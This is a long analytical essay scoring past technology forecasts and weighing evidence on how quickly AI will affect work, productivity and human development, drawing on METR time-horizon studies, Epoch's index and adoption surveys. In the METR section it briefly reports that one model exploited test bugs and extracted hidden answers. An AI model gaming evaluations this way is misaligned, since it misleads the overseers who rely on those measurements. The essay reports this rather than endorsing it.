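Driverless taxi services are growing quickly. Waymo, the largest American operator, gave about 15 million rides in 2025. Even if each ride covered ten passenger-miles, the total would be 150 million passenger-miles, or about 0.004% of the 4 trillion that Americans travelled in 2015.

Late regulatory approval does not excuse the original forecast, because the 2021 date was part of it and Arbib and Seba allowed only that the change might come sooner. On its *Transport-as-a-Service* web page, RethinkX now predicts the 95% within ten years of approval and leaves out 2030. If those ten years began in August 2023, when California let two companies charge for driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco, the new deadline is 2033. Arbib and Seba also said that regulation, not technical ability, would decide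 how much driving the cars did for themselves. But the technology was not ready. Cruise, Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, stopped its driverless service two months after the California decision, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and never resumed it.

### Cattle and fermented protein

Precision fermentation uses microbes altered to produce a chosen protein, such as one found in milk. In *Rethinking Food and Agriculture 2020-2030*, Tubb and Seba (2019) expected these proteins to cost no more than animal proteins by 2021–23 and a fifth as much by 2030. Protein makes up only 3.3% of milk, but they thought replacing it would be enough to make the dairy industry collapse. They forecast that by 2030 the United States would have half as many cattle, demand for cattle products would have fallen by 70%, and the dairy market would have shrunk by almost 90%.

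This forecast relied on costs falling very steeply. International Business Times' *Will The Beef And Dairy Industries Really Collapse By 2030?* quotes RethinkX's figures of $1 million per kilogram in 2000, about $100 in 2019 and $10 by 2023–25. The first two figures imply a fall of about 38% a year, and at that rate the price would reach $10 late in 2023, so the forecast continued the old trend. The assessor should ask, as with von Foerster's population curve, whether the cause of the trend would last. Better microbes can cut costs enormously at first, but producers also have to pay for steel tanks, sugar and power, which don't become 38% cheaper every year.

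No government publishes a price series for fermented milk protein, so official statistics can't settle the cost forecast, but they can show whether the predicted effects followed. US Department of Agriculture figures show that milk production grew by about 3%, from about 218 billion pounds in 2019 to 226 billion in 2024, although the dairy market had been predicted to be collapsing by then.

Cattle numbers fell 9%, from 94.8 million in January 2019 to 86.2 million in January 2026, well short of the 30% or so that a steady path would have required. They also fell for a different reason, which was that drought dried up pasture and made feed expensive, so ranchers sold animals they would otherwise have bred. Ground beef rose from under $4 a pound in 2019 to over $6 in late 2025, whereas its price should have dropped if shoppers had been abandoning beef.

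Tubb and Seba were more careful than RethinkX's other authors. They called their cost curves a "first pass" based on limited data and said the timing could shift by "a handful of years". It is therefore too early to say that their 2030 figures will never come true, though nothing in the statistics suggests that the change they predicted has begun.

### How RethinkX marked its own work

Arbib and Seba deserve some credit for scoring their own forecasts, because most forecasters never check their predictions. They list several successes, and two are impressive. In 2010 Seba predicted that solar electricity would cost 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020, and it fell from 15 cents to below 4. He also predicted that batteries would fall from $1,100 per kilowatt-hour to $200 or less. They reached about $150, while the consultancy PwC had expected $300. RethinkX chose these examples itself, so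 they don't give a success rate, but they show that Seba has been good at forecasting the cost of equipment.

Other entries on the list don't hold up. In 2017 RethinkX predicted that driverless taxis would help cut oil demand by 30 million barrels a day by 2030, and in June 2020 its founders wrote, "It has already happened." But pandemic lockdowns had caused the drop, and demand recovered when they ended. The founders also wrote that the predicted fall in the resale value of cars was "happening now", but American used-car prices rose by about 40% over the year to January 2022.

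Arbib and Seba claimed another success by changing what they measured. They had calculated that autonomous technology could be five times safer than human drivers by 2020. To confirm this, they cited Tesla's figures for cars using Autopilot, which needs a human driver to watch the road and step in. Those figures measure how safe drivers are with Autopilot's help, mostly on easy roads.

The claim about the whole decade has also changed. RethinkX's *Disruption* web page now says that six sectors will be disrupted in the 2020s. The added sector is labour, where advances in AI would matter most. An assessor should score the original five, although these provide fewer than five tests because Arbib and Seba wrote in 2020 that information had already been disrupted.

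### The lists of December 2019

Just before the pandemic, magazines asked dozens of people what the 2020s would bring. Their answers are useful because the respondents came from many fields and did not share a theory.

The best forecast was about medicine. In Fortune's *25 ideas that will shape the 2020s* (2019), the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the gene-editing method CRISPR, expected the United States to approve a first CRISPR medicine in less than ten years. She pointed to early results in blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease. The United States approved one for sickle-cell disease in December 2023. It costs about $2.2 million per patient and requires chemotherapy, so few people have had it. Doudna also expected genome editing to turn towards preventing disease, but it hasn't.

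Fortune's Geoff Colvin predicted that people would stop wondering whether a message, voice or image came from a human, because often they couldn't know, and that "we'll be okay with that". He was right about the technology. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model told to play a character, and picked one of the models as the human 73% of the time. But people aren't okay with it. About three-quarters of Americans said in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that it was very or extremely important to be able to tell AI-made content from human work.

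Colvin also predicted that people would rediscover the value of meeting face to face, but offices closed within months. According to the Census Bureau, 5.7% of American workers mainly worked from home in 2019, 17.9% did in 2021 and 13.8% still did in 2023. A virus that none of the forecasts mentioned had caused one of the largest changes in working life in decades.

Two other forecasts in Fortune have not yet reached their deadlines. Christiana Figueres, a former head of the UN's climate body, thought people would probably be unable to buy a new combustion car by 2030. John Mackey, then chief executive of Whole Foods, felt certain that meat grown from cells would break through within the decade. American regulators approved the first such meat in 2023, but only tiny amounts have reached customers, and several states have banned it.

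Gizmodo's *The Most Futuristic Developments We Can Expect in the Next 10 Years* included conflicting forecasts about AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expected machines to drive unsupervised, write captivating news articles and produce fakes that people couldn't detect. All of this has happened to some degree. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to attract less investment, fewer start-ups and fewer students. He reasoned, sensibly, that enthusiasm for automation had risen and fallen several times since the 1930s. He has been wrong so far. Private investment in AI reached about $109 billion in the United States alone in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Transport researcher Sarah Kaufman's prediction of "no vehicle ownership in cities" looks as unlikely as RethinkX's.

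Gizmodo also repeated a 2018 estimate that automation would eliminate 75 million jobs by 2022 and create 133 million. Nobody can score this estimate properly, because statistics agencies count how many people have jobs but don't record which jobs automation eliminated, and the pandemic disrupted employment everywhere during that period.

The futurist David Houle made a claim that is even harder to test, that the 2020s would bring more change than any period of 30 to 50 years in history. After 27 months, he offered an "accountability column" in *The Disruptive 2020s* (Houle, 2022), citing the pandemic, the storming of the US Capitol, inflation, the war in Ukraine, growing sales of electric cars and a strong stock market. This list can't support the claim, because he sets no measure of change and doesn't compare the 2020s with any other period. Major events can be listed for any decade, and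 the years from 1914 to 1945 brought two world wars, a deadlier influenza pandemic, the Great Depression and the atomic bomb.

### AI's contribution to output

Consultancies made similarly optimistic forecasts in dollars. In *Sizing the prize* (2017), PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, making it as much as 14% larger than it would otherwise be. In *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), the McKinsey Global Institute estimated the gain at about $13 trillion by 2030, or 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, assuming that about 70% of companies would be using at least one kind of AI by then.

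Companies adopted AI sooner than McKinsey assumed. In its 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, though a respondent could say yes if only a few people used a chatbot. Faster economic growth isn't visible yet: the International Monetary Fund put world growth at about 3.3% in 2024, below the 2000 to 2019 average of 3.7%.

Slow growth doesn't refute either forecast, because both compare the real economy with an imaginary one without AI, where growth might have been even slower. McKinsey also expected most of the gain late in the decade. It is too early to score either forecast, and the words "up to" make PwC's figure almost impossible to refute even in 2030. An assessor can only note that the part about adoption came true first and that we could infer little about output from it.

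### What careful forecasters expected of AI

People who studied AI timelines in detail were mostly much more cautious about the 2020s. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Taken together, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. They also expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026 and drive a truck by about 2027. ChatGPT could write the essay in 2022, about four years early, and a company began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025, about two years early.

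Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used a different method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI, using living things as a guide. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a person who has lived for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, has used about

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

At the other extreme, she estimated that all of animal evolution took about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to figures between these, based on how much data a neural network as powerful as a brain would need. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies' spending would grow, to estimate when someone could afford the training.

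Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 15%, partly because she had loosened her criteria for what AI would have to do. In 2021, Karnofsky used her work and other evidence to estimate a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Neither thought transformative AI would probably arrive in the 2020s.

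One event can't prove a probability right or wrong, but it can show that a forecaster was more surprised than others. A common measure is the Brier score:

(probability given − result)^2

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% always scores 0.25. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, someone who gave it 10% will score 0.81, which is poor. If it doesn't, they will score 0.01. Cotra and Karnofsky will have to wait for their results, but forecasters in a 2022 tournament already have some of theirs.

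### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions) to forecast dangers to humanity and related technologies. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, and they published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

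One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. Superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that result would be about 0.95 and 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. The result favours the experts by a Bayes factor of 3.7, the ratio of the two probabilities.

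The other AI questions show the same error:

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

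These forecasters were too pessimistic about AI, but they were too optimistic about technologies that required financing and building plants. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

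Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions suited these formulas, because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the formula that continued the trend.

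The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI than the rest, as the correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run danger was close to zero. The superforecasters' failure to predict the mathematics result is therefore not enough reason to reject their low estimates of extinction risk. It is a better reason to doubt their forecasts of what AI will be able to do. They put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom judging whether it had arrived, while experts put it at 9%.

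### Technical ability and social change

The reasons behind the forecasts show a pattern that the scores alone would hide.

| Forecast | Reason given | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage batteries get 15% cheaper each year | Larger factories, better technology | Both continued | Right for the stated reason so far |
| A CRISPR medicine wins US approval within ten years | Early trial results | Approval followed from trials | Right for the stated reason |
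| World sales of new combustion cars peak by 2020 | Driverless electric fleets | They peaked in 2017; a slump in China, the pandemic and privately owned electric cars kept them down | Right for another reason |
| US cattle numbers fall | Cheap fermented protein | Drought | Right direction for another reason, far too small |
| New combustion cars vanish from US showrooms by 2024 | Much cheaper driverless rides | People kept buying them | Wrong |
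| Interest and investment in AI fall | Past cycles of enthusiasm | Both rose | Wrong so far |

The forecasts that were right for the stated reason were about what engineers and scientists could make, and at what price. RethinkX went wrong when it inferred the behaviour of a whole country from a price. Arbib and Seba assumed that the savings would "override all other factors" in people's choices. But a cheap ride has to be available before anyone can choose it. Even then, people keep cars they have already paid for, and regulators, insurers and voters also influence the outcome. A forecast of social change is right only if the technical forecast is right and several other things happen too. If AI has a 70% chance of being able to do some kind of work by a certain date, and employers have a 40% chance of handing that work over within the window if it can, the chance of both is 28%.

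The evidence suggests that careful forecasters have tended to expect AI's abilities later than they arrived, while enthusiasts have tended to expect whole industries to collapse too early. The sample is small, and many of the failed forecasts came from one think tank. The results also don't divide neatly into technical successes and social failures. RethinkX was wrong about when driverless cars would work, and the tournament's forecasters were wrong about hydrogen. Social change can also be fast, as when working life changed enormously in a few weeks of 2020.

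AI might also spread faster than taxis or fermented milk, because a company can start using a new model the day it comes out, without replacing a fleet or building a factory. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Such fast adoption is a good argument for expecting a quick transformation. But organisations can use AI without handing work over to it, and McKinsey's survey found AI in use at most large organisations years before anyone could see its effect on economic growth.

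Whether AI reaches the test claim's threshold of a quarter of paid work therefore depends as much on employers as on machines. An assessor should allow for AI becoming capable of the work earlier than past experts expected, then separately estimate how long employers will take to hand it over. A catastrophe, the other way to meet the timing criterion, needs its own estimate because it wouldn't depend on employers reorganising.

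## Judging whether AI's largest effects will fall within the decade

Before AI can improve or damage human development, a model must be able to do a task, people must use it for that task, their output must change, and the change must affect someone's health, schooling or income. Researchers measure each of these stages. At the end of 2026, the figures for ability are very high and those for use are fairly high, but the figures for output and human development show little sign of an effect from AI.

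The test claim depends mostly on the later stages. To meet the timing criterion without a catastrophe, AI must do a quarter of 2025's paid work by the end of 2035, which depends on how much people use it. To meet the size criterion, it must change the world's average HDI by 0.05. AI's ability matters because it limits both how much work AI does and how much it changes HDI.

### What AI systems can do

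The best-known measure of ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent, a model equipped with tools for working through many steps, six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simple form:

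P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives 1/2. An 80% success rate requires (t/h)^b to be 1/4, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

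*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. METR's January 2026 table implied a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024, although METR corrected a mistake in its method that March. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

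Which doubling time is right hardly matters for the test claim, because if the trend continues at anything like these rates, AI will be doing month-long software tasks well before 2035. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. AI would reach a month in May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, and in spring 2028 if each takes seven. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, but even starting from 5 hours and doubling every seven months, AI would reach a month by early 2029.

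The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit, and it was running out of them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and reported only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, was hard to measure for a different reason, because it exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers. METR estimated its horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

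Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we learn "almost nothing" from the measure about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. They involve no colleagues or customers, and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR accepts most of this, and adds that its human testers were new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. But METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels. The trend is therefore better evidence than the level. An assessor can conclude from the trend that AI is improving quickly at many things, but a 12-hour horizon doesn't show that AI can do a day and a half of anyone's job.

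METR tried to fix some of these faults in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported results from a new set of tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress remained exponential where a computer could check the answer. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement seems to be improving too, from a low level. The newest models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

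The research group Epoch AI avoids the ceiling by combining many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. When models master one test, Epoch can add a harder one, and the models that took both tests link them to the same scale. The drawback is that an ECI point has no everyday meaning, and most of the tests still have answers that a computer can check. Epoch's score for the best model rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last of these gains is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch reports as the trend since 2024. Judged by released models, progress has been very fast but hasn't sped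 up much in the past year.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The picture inside Anthropic is different. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

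The speed-up shows most clearly in models Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from one jump with Mythos.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring or a new source of data might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long. The 80% figure is METR's judgement, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the published report.

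Other figures from the laboratories are much larger. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. None of these figures measures progress, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, and many of them will fail.

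*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when such help would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. Better AI makes research more productive, and research produces more efficient algorithms, which improve AI further. Good ideas get harder to find, so whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round.

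They estimate that the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point of ability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the return has been about 9%. A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. In the estimates they use, multiplying the efficiency of algorithms by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the ECI. If we assume for simplicity that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, the strength of the loop is the return per point times 6.5:

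- at the threshold: 0.15 × 6.5 = 0.98, or about 1
- at the estimated return: 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59

At 0.59, a gain of one point leads to another 0.59 points, then 0.35, then 0.20 and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still double the pace of progress, so METR's finding at Anthropic is compatible with the economists' estimate. METR's finding also doesn't show that the pace will double again.

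The 9% is an average over a period in which the return was rising, so the current figure may be higher. The estimate is also very uncertain. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Whether the loop gets stronger depends on the kind of research AI can do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. METR tested this idea on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. An agent contributes only if it finds improvements for less than that. The Decoder reports that six models, each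 given up to $10,000 to improve on a version from March 2026, made only small contributions.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. On this evidence, an assessor should expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly until at least 2028 and treat runaway acceleration as a real possibility, though nobody has observed it yet.

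### From use to output

Businesses are adopting AI steadily. The US Census Bureau asks companies every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any part of the business. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share saying yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, about half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2030. An older question covered only AI used to produce goods or services and gave much lower figures, such as 3.7% in September 2023. Joining the two series creates a jump in adoption that comes from the change of wording.

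Like McKinsey's 2024 adoption survey, this series counts even the lightest users, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming comes closer to measuring that. In August 2025 they estimated that American workers used generative AI during 5.7% of their working hours and saved time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. Time saved is a better guide to the work AI has taken over, because a person using AI is still working. That share would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach the test claim's 25% by the end of 2035. Such growth is fast but not absurd for a new technology, and the estimate predates the agents of 2026.

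Companies' profits have changed less than their use of AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

The most informative study of why this happens is about software, where AI is strongest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched the activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of changes developers made by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the extra code led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four app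 marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total app use didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and find customers. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple model with that elasticity, and with AI and human effort weighted equally, is

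output = (0.5 × AI^(−3) + 0.5 × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises by 180% to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26% if human effort stayed the same. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the 30% that the study found. If AI learns to do the reviewing and deciding as well, human effort will no longer limit output, which could then rise very quickly.

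AI doesn't always help the least experienced workers most. Conceição cited evidence that it does among call-centre staff, but Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a study of programmers in which only experienced users gained. The study found that AI had raised output by 3.6% by the end of 2024, though the tools have improved since then.

Effects on the whole economy are harder still to detect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. American output per hour grew by more than 2% in 2024, against about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But productivity also changes with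 recessions, hiring and investment, and one year of faster growth is well within the normal range.

Weak productivity figures do not prove that a technology is minor. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up strongly from 1995, once companies had reorganised around computers. Someone in 1987 who correctly expected computers to matter enormously could easily have misjudged which decade the effects would arrive in.

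### What has reached people's lives

Human development has been slowing while AI has been advancing. The 2025 Human Development Report projected the smallest annual rise in the HDI since 1990, excluding the crisis years of 2020 and 2021, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD. The 2026 report, which UNDP published on 1 December, shows no improvement. The world's HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of its average annual rise from 1999 to 2019, according to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low*. At this rate, the world average will reach the "very high" level in about 2060 instead of 2030.

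The world economy still grew by about 2.3%. After allowing for population growth, that would have raised the HDI by roughly 0.0007 through income alone, so health and schooling can have added very little. NDTV Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* reports that UNDP blames conflict, food shortages and an unstable climate, among other things. The slowdown therefore isn't evidence that AI is harmful or useless, but it does show that economic growth won't automatically make people healthier or better educated. That matters for anyone who expects AI to help the poor by making the world richer.

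The same figures show how demanding the size criterion is. At the pace of 1999 to 2019, a rise of 0.05 would take ten years, and at the 2025 pace, fifty. In 2023 the world had a life expectancy of 73.4 years, an income of about $20,300 per person and an HDI of 0.756. Any one of these changes would raise it by about 0.05:

- income slightly more than triples, to about $63,000, and nothing else changes
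- life expectancy rises by more than 11 years and nothing else changes
- income doubles and life expectancy rises by four years

An AI that added one percentage point to economic growth every year from 2036 to 2085 would be one of the most important inventions in history, but the extra income alone would raise the average HDI over that period by only about 0.012. To meet the size criterion, AI must greatly improve health or schooling as well, make growth several times faster, or do harm on a similar scale.

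Trials in poorer countries show that useful effects are possible. World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their paper, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), reports a gain of 0.31 standard deviations on the final test, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the additional teaching time may explain some of the gain. Unsupervised use can harm learning. In Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better on mathematics practice problems, but scored 17% worse than other pupils in an exam taken without the chatbot.

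OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi in 2025. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no statistically significant difference in whether patients said they had recovered. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the study was not designed to detect effects on survival.

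Even if AI greatly improved teaching, the HDI would barely rise for years. The index counts years of schooling, so it wouldn't change if children learned twice as much in the same time. Today's pupils also don't enter its figure for adult schooling until they turn 25. Its health measure could change sooner, since a drop in infant deaths raises life expectancy immediately. An assessor who wants early evidence of AI's effect on human development should therefore compare test scores and death rates in places that have adopted AI with those in similar places that haven't.

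### Fast change or slow diffusion

People who expect an enormous change within the decade think these later stages will soon catch up. The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI learns to program better than any person, then to do AI research, and each new model arrives sooner than the last. AI becomes superintelligent within about a year. It then designs robots and the factories to build them, so it soon does physical work as well as desk work.

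The evidence of 2026 has strengthened this view. Mowshowitz reads METR's report on Anthropic as placing AI research several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If either company succeeds, the adoption of past technologies may be a poor guide to the adoption of AI. Factories had to install electricity, and offices had to train people to use computers, but an AI that can do a whole remote job could join a company much as a new employee does, using the same email and documents and asking its manager what to do. Because it could also reorganise the business, the human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured might disappear.

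In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the view that AI's largest effects will fall within the decade. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so the word doesn't imply that its effects will be small. Their main argument is that inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products and change how they work all take time. The last stage is limited by how fast organisations and laws can change. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors, for example, gained little for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings, work and training around the motors.

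Narayanan and Kapoor also think danger slows adoption. When a mistake can kill someone, regulators and companies have good reason to test a system slowly in real use, since good results before then can mislead. For example, a tool that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Many jobs also depend on unwritten knowledge that AI can gain only through access to real workplaces. Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

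The two camps mostly accept the same measurements but disagree about what happens next. They dispute whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to judgement. Companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in programming but hard when success takes years to observe, as in choosing a research direction. The camps also disagree about whether firms must reorganise before AI can do much of their work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a middle possibility, in which AI quickly improves at "narrow" skills, such as improving its own algorithms, but more slowly at the "broad" skills that most of the economy needs. The fast view would then be right about AI laboratories but wrong about most of the economy.

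Observations over the next four years could mostly settle whether AI's largest effects will fall within the decade. The thresholds below are illustrative, and both camps should be able to amend them before the results are known.

| Measure at the end of 2030 | Fast change predicts | Slow diffusion predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2025's paid work that AI does | Over 10% and rising steeply | Under 5% |
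| Growth in American output per hour, average for 2028 to 2030 | Over 4% a year | Under 2.5% a year |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | Most | Few |
| Extra software releases compared with extra code | Nearly equal | Still far behind |
| AI progress when computing power and staff stop growing | Keeps speeding up | Slows down |

The productivity figure is the hardest for either camp to explain away, because the United States has never sustained 4% for long, even in the computer boom. The last row would provide the best evidence about the research loop, but companies won't stop expanding just to collect it. They could instead randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power and staff, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, and publish how much progress each team made.

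### How to read a forecast

Published forecasts are a check on an assessor's own reasoning, but they are easy to misread. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100 and, on the assumption that it would, a median year of 2050. A headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be wrong. A median year means an even chance of arrival by then, and that even chance applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives at all:

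0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

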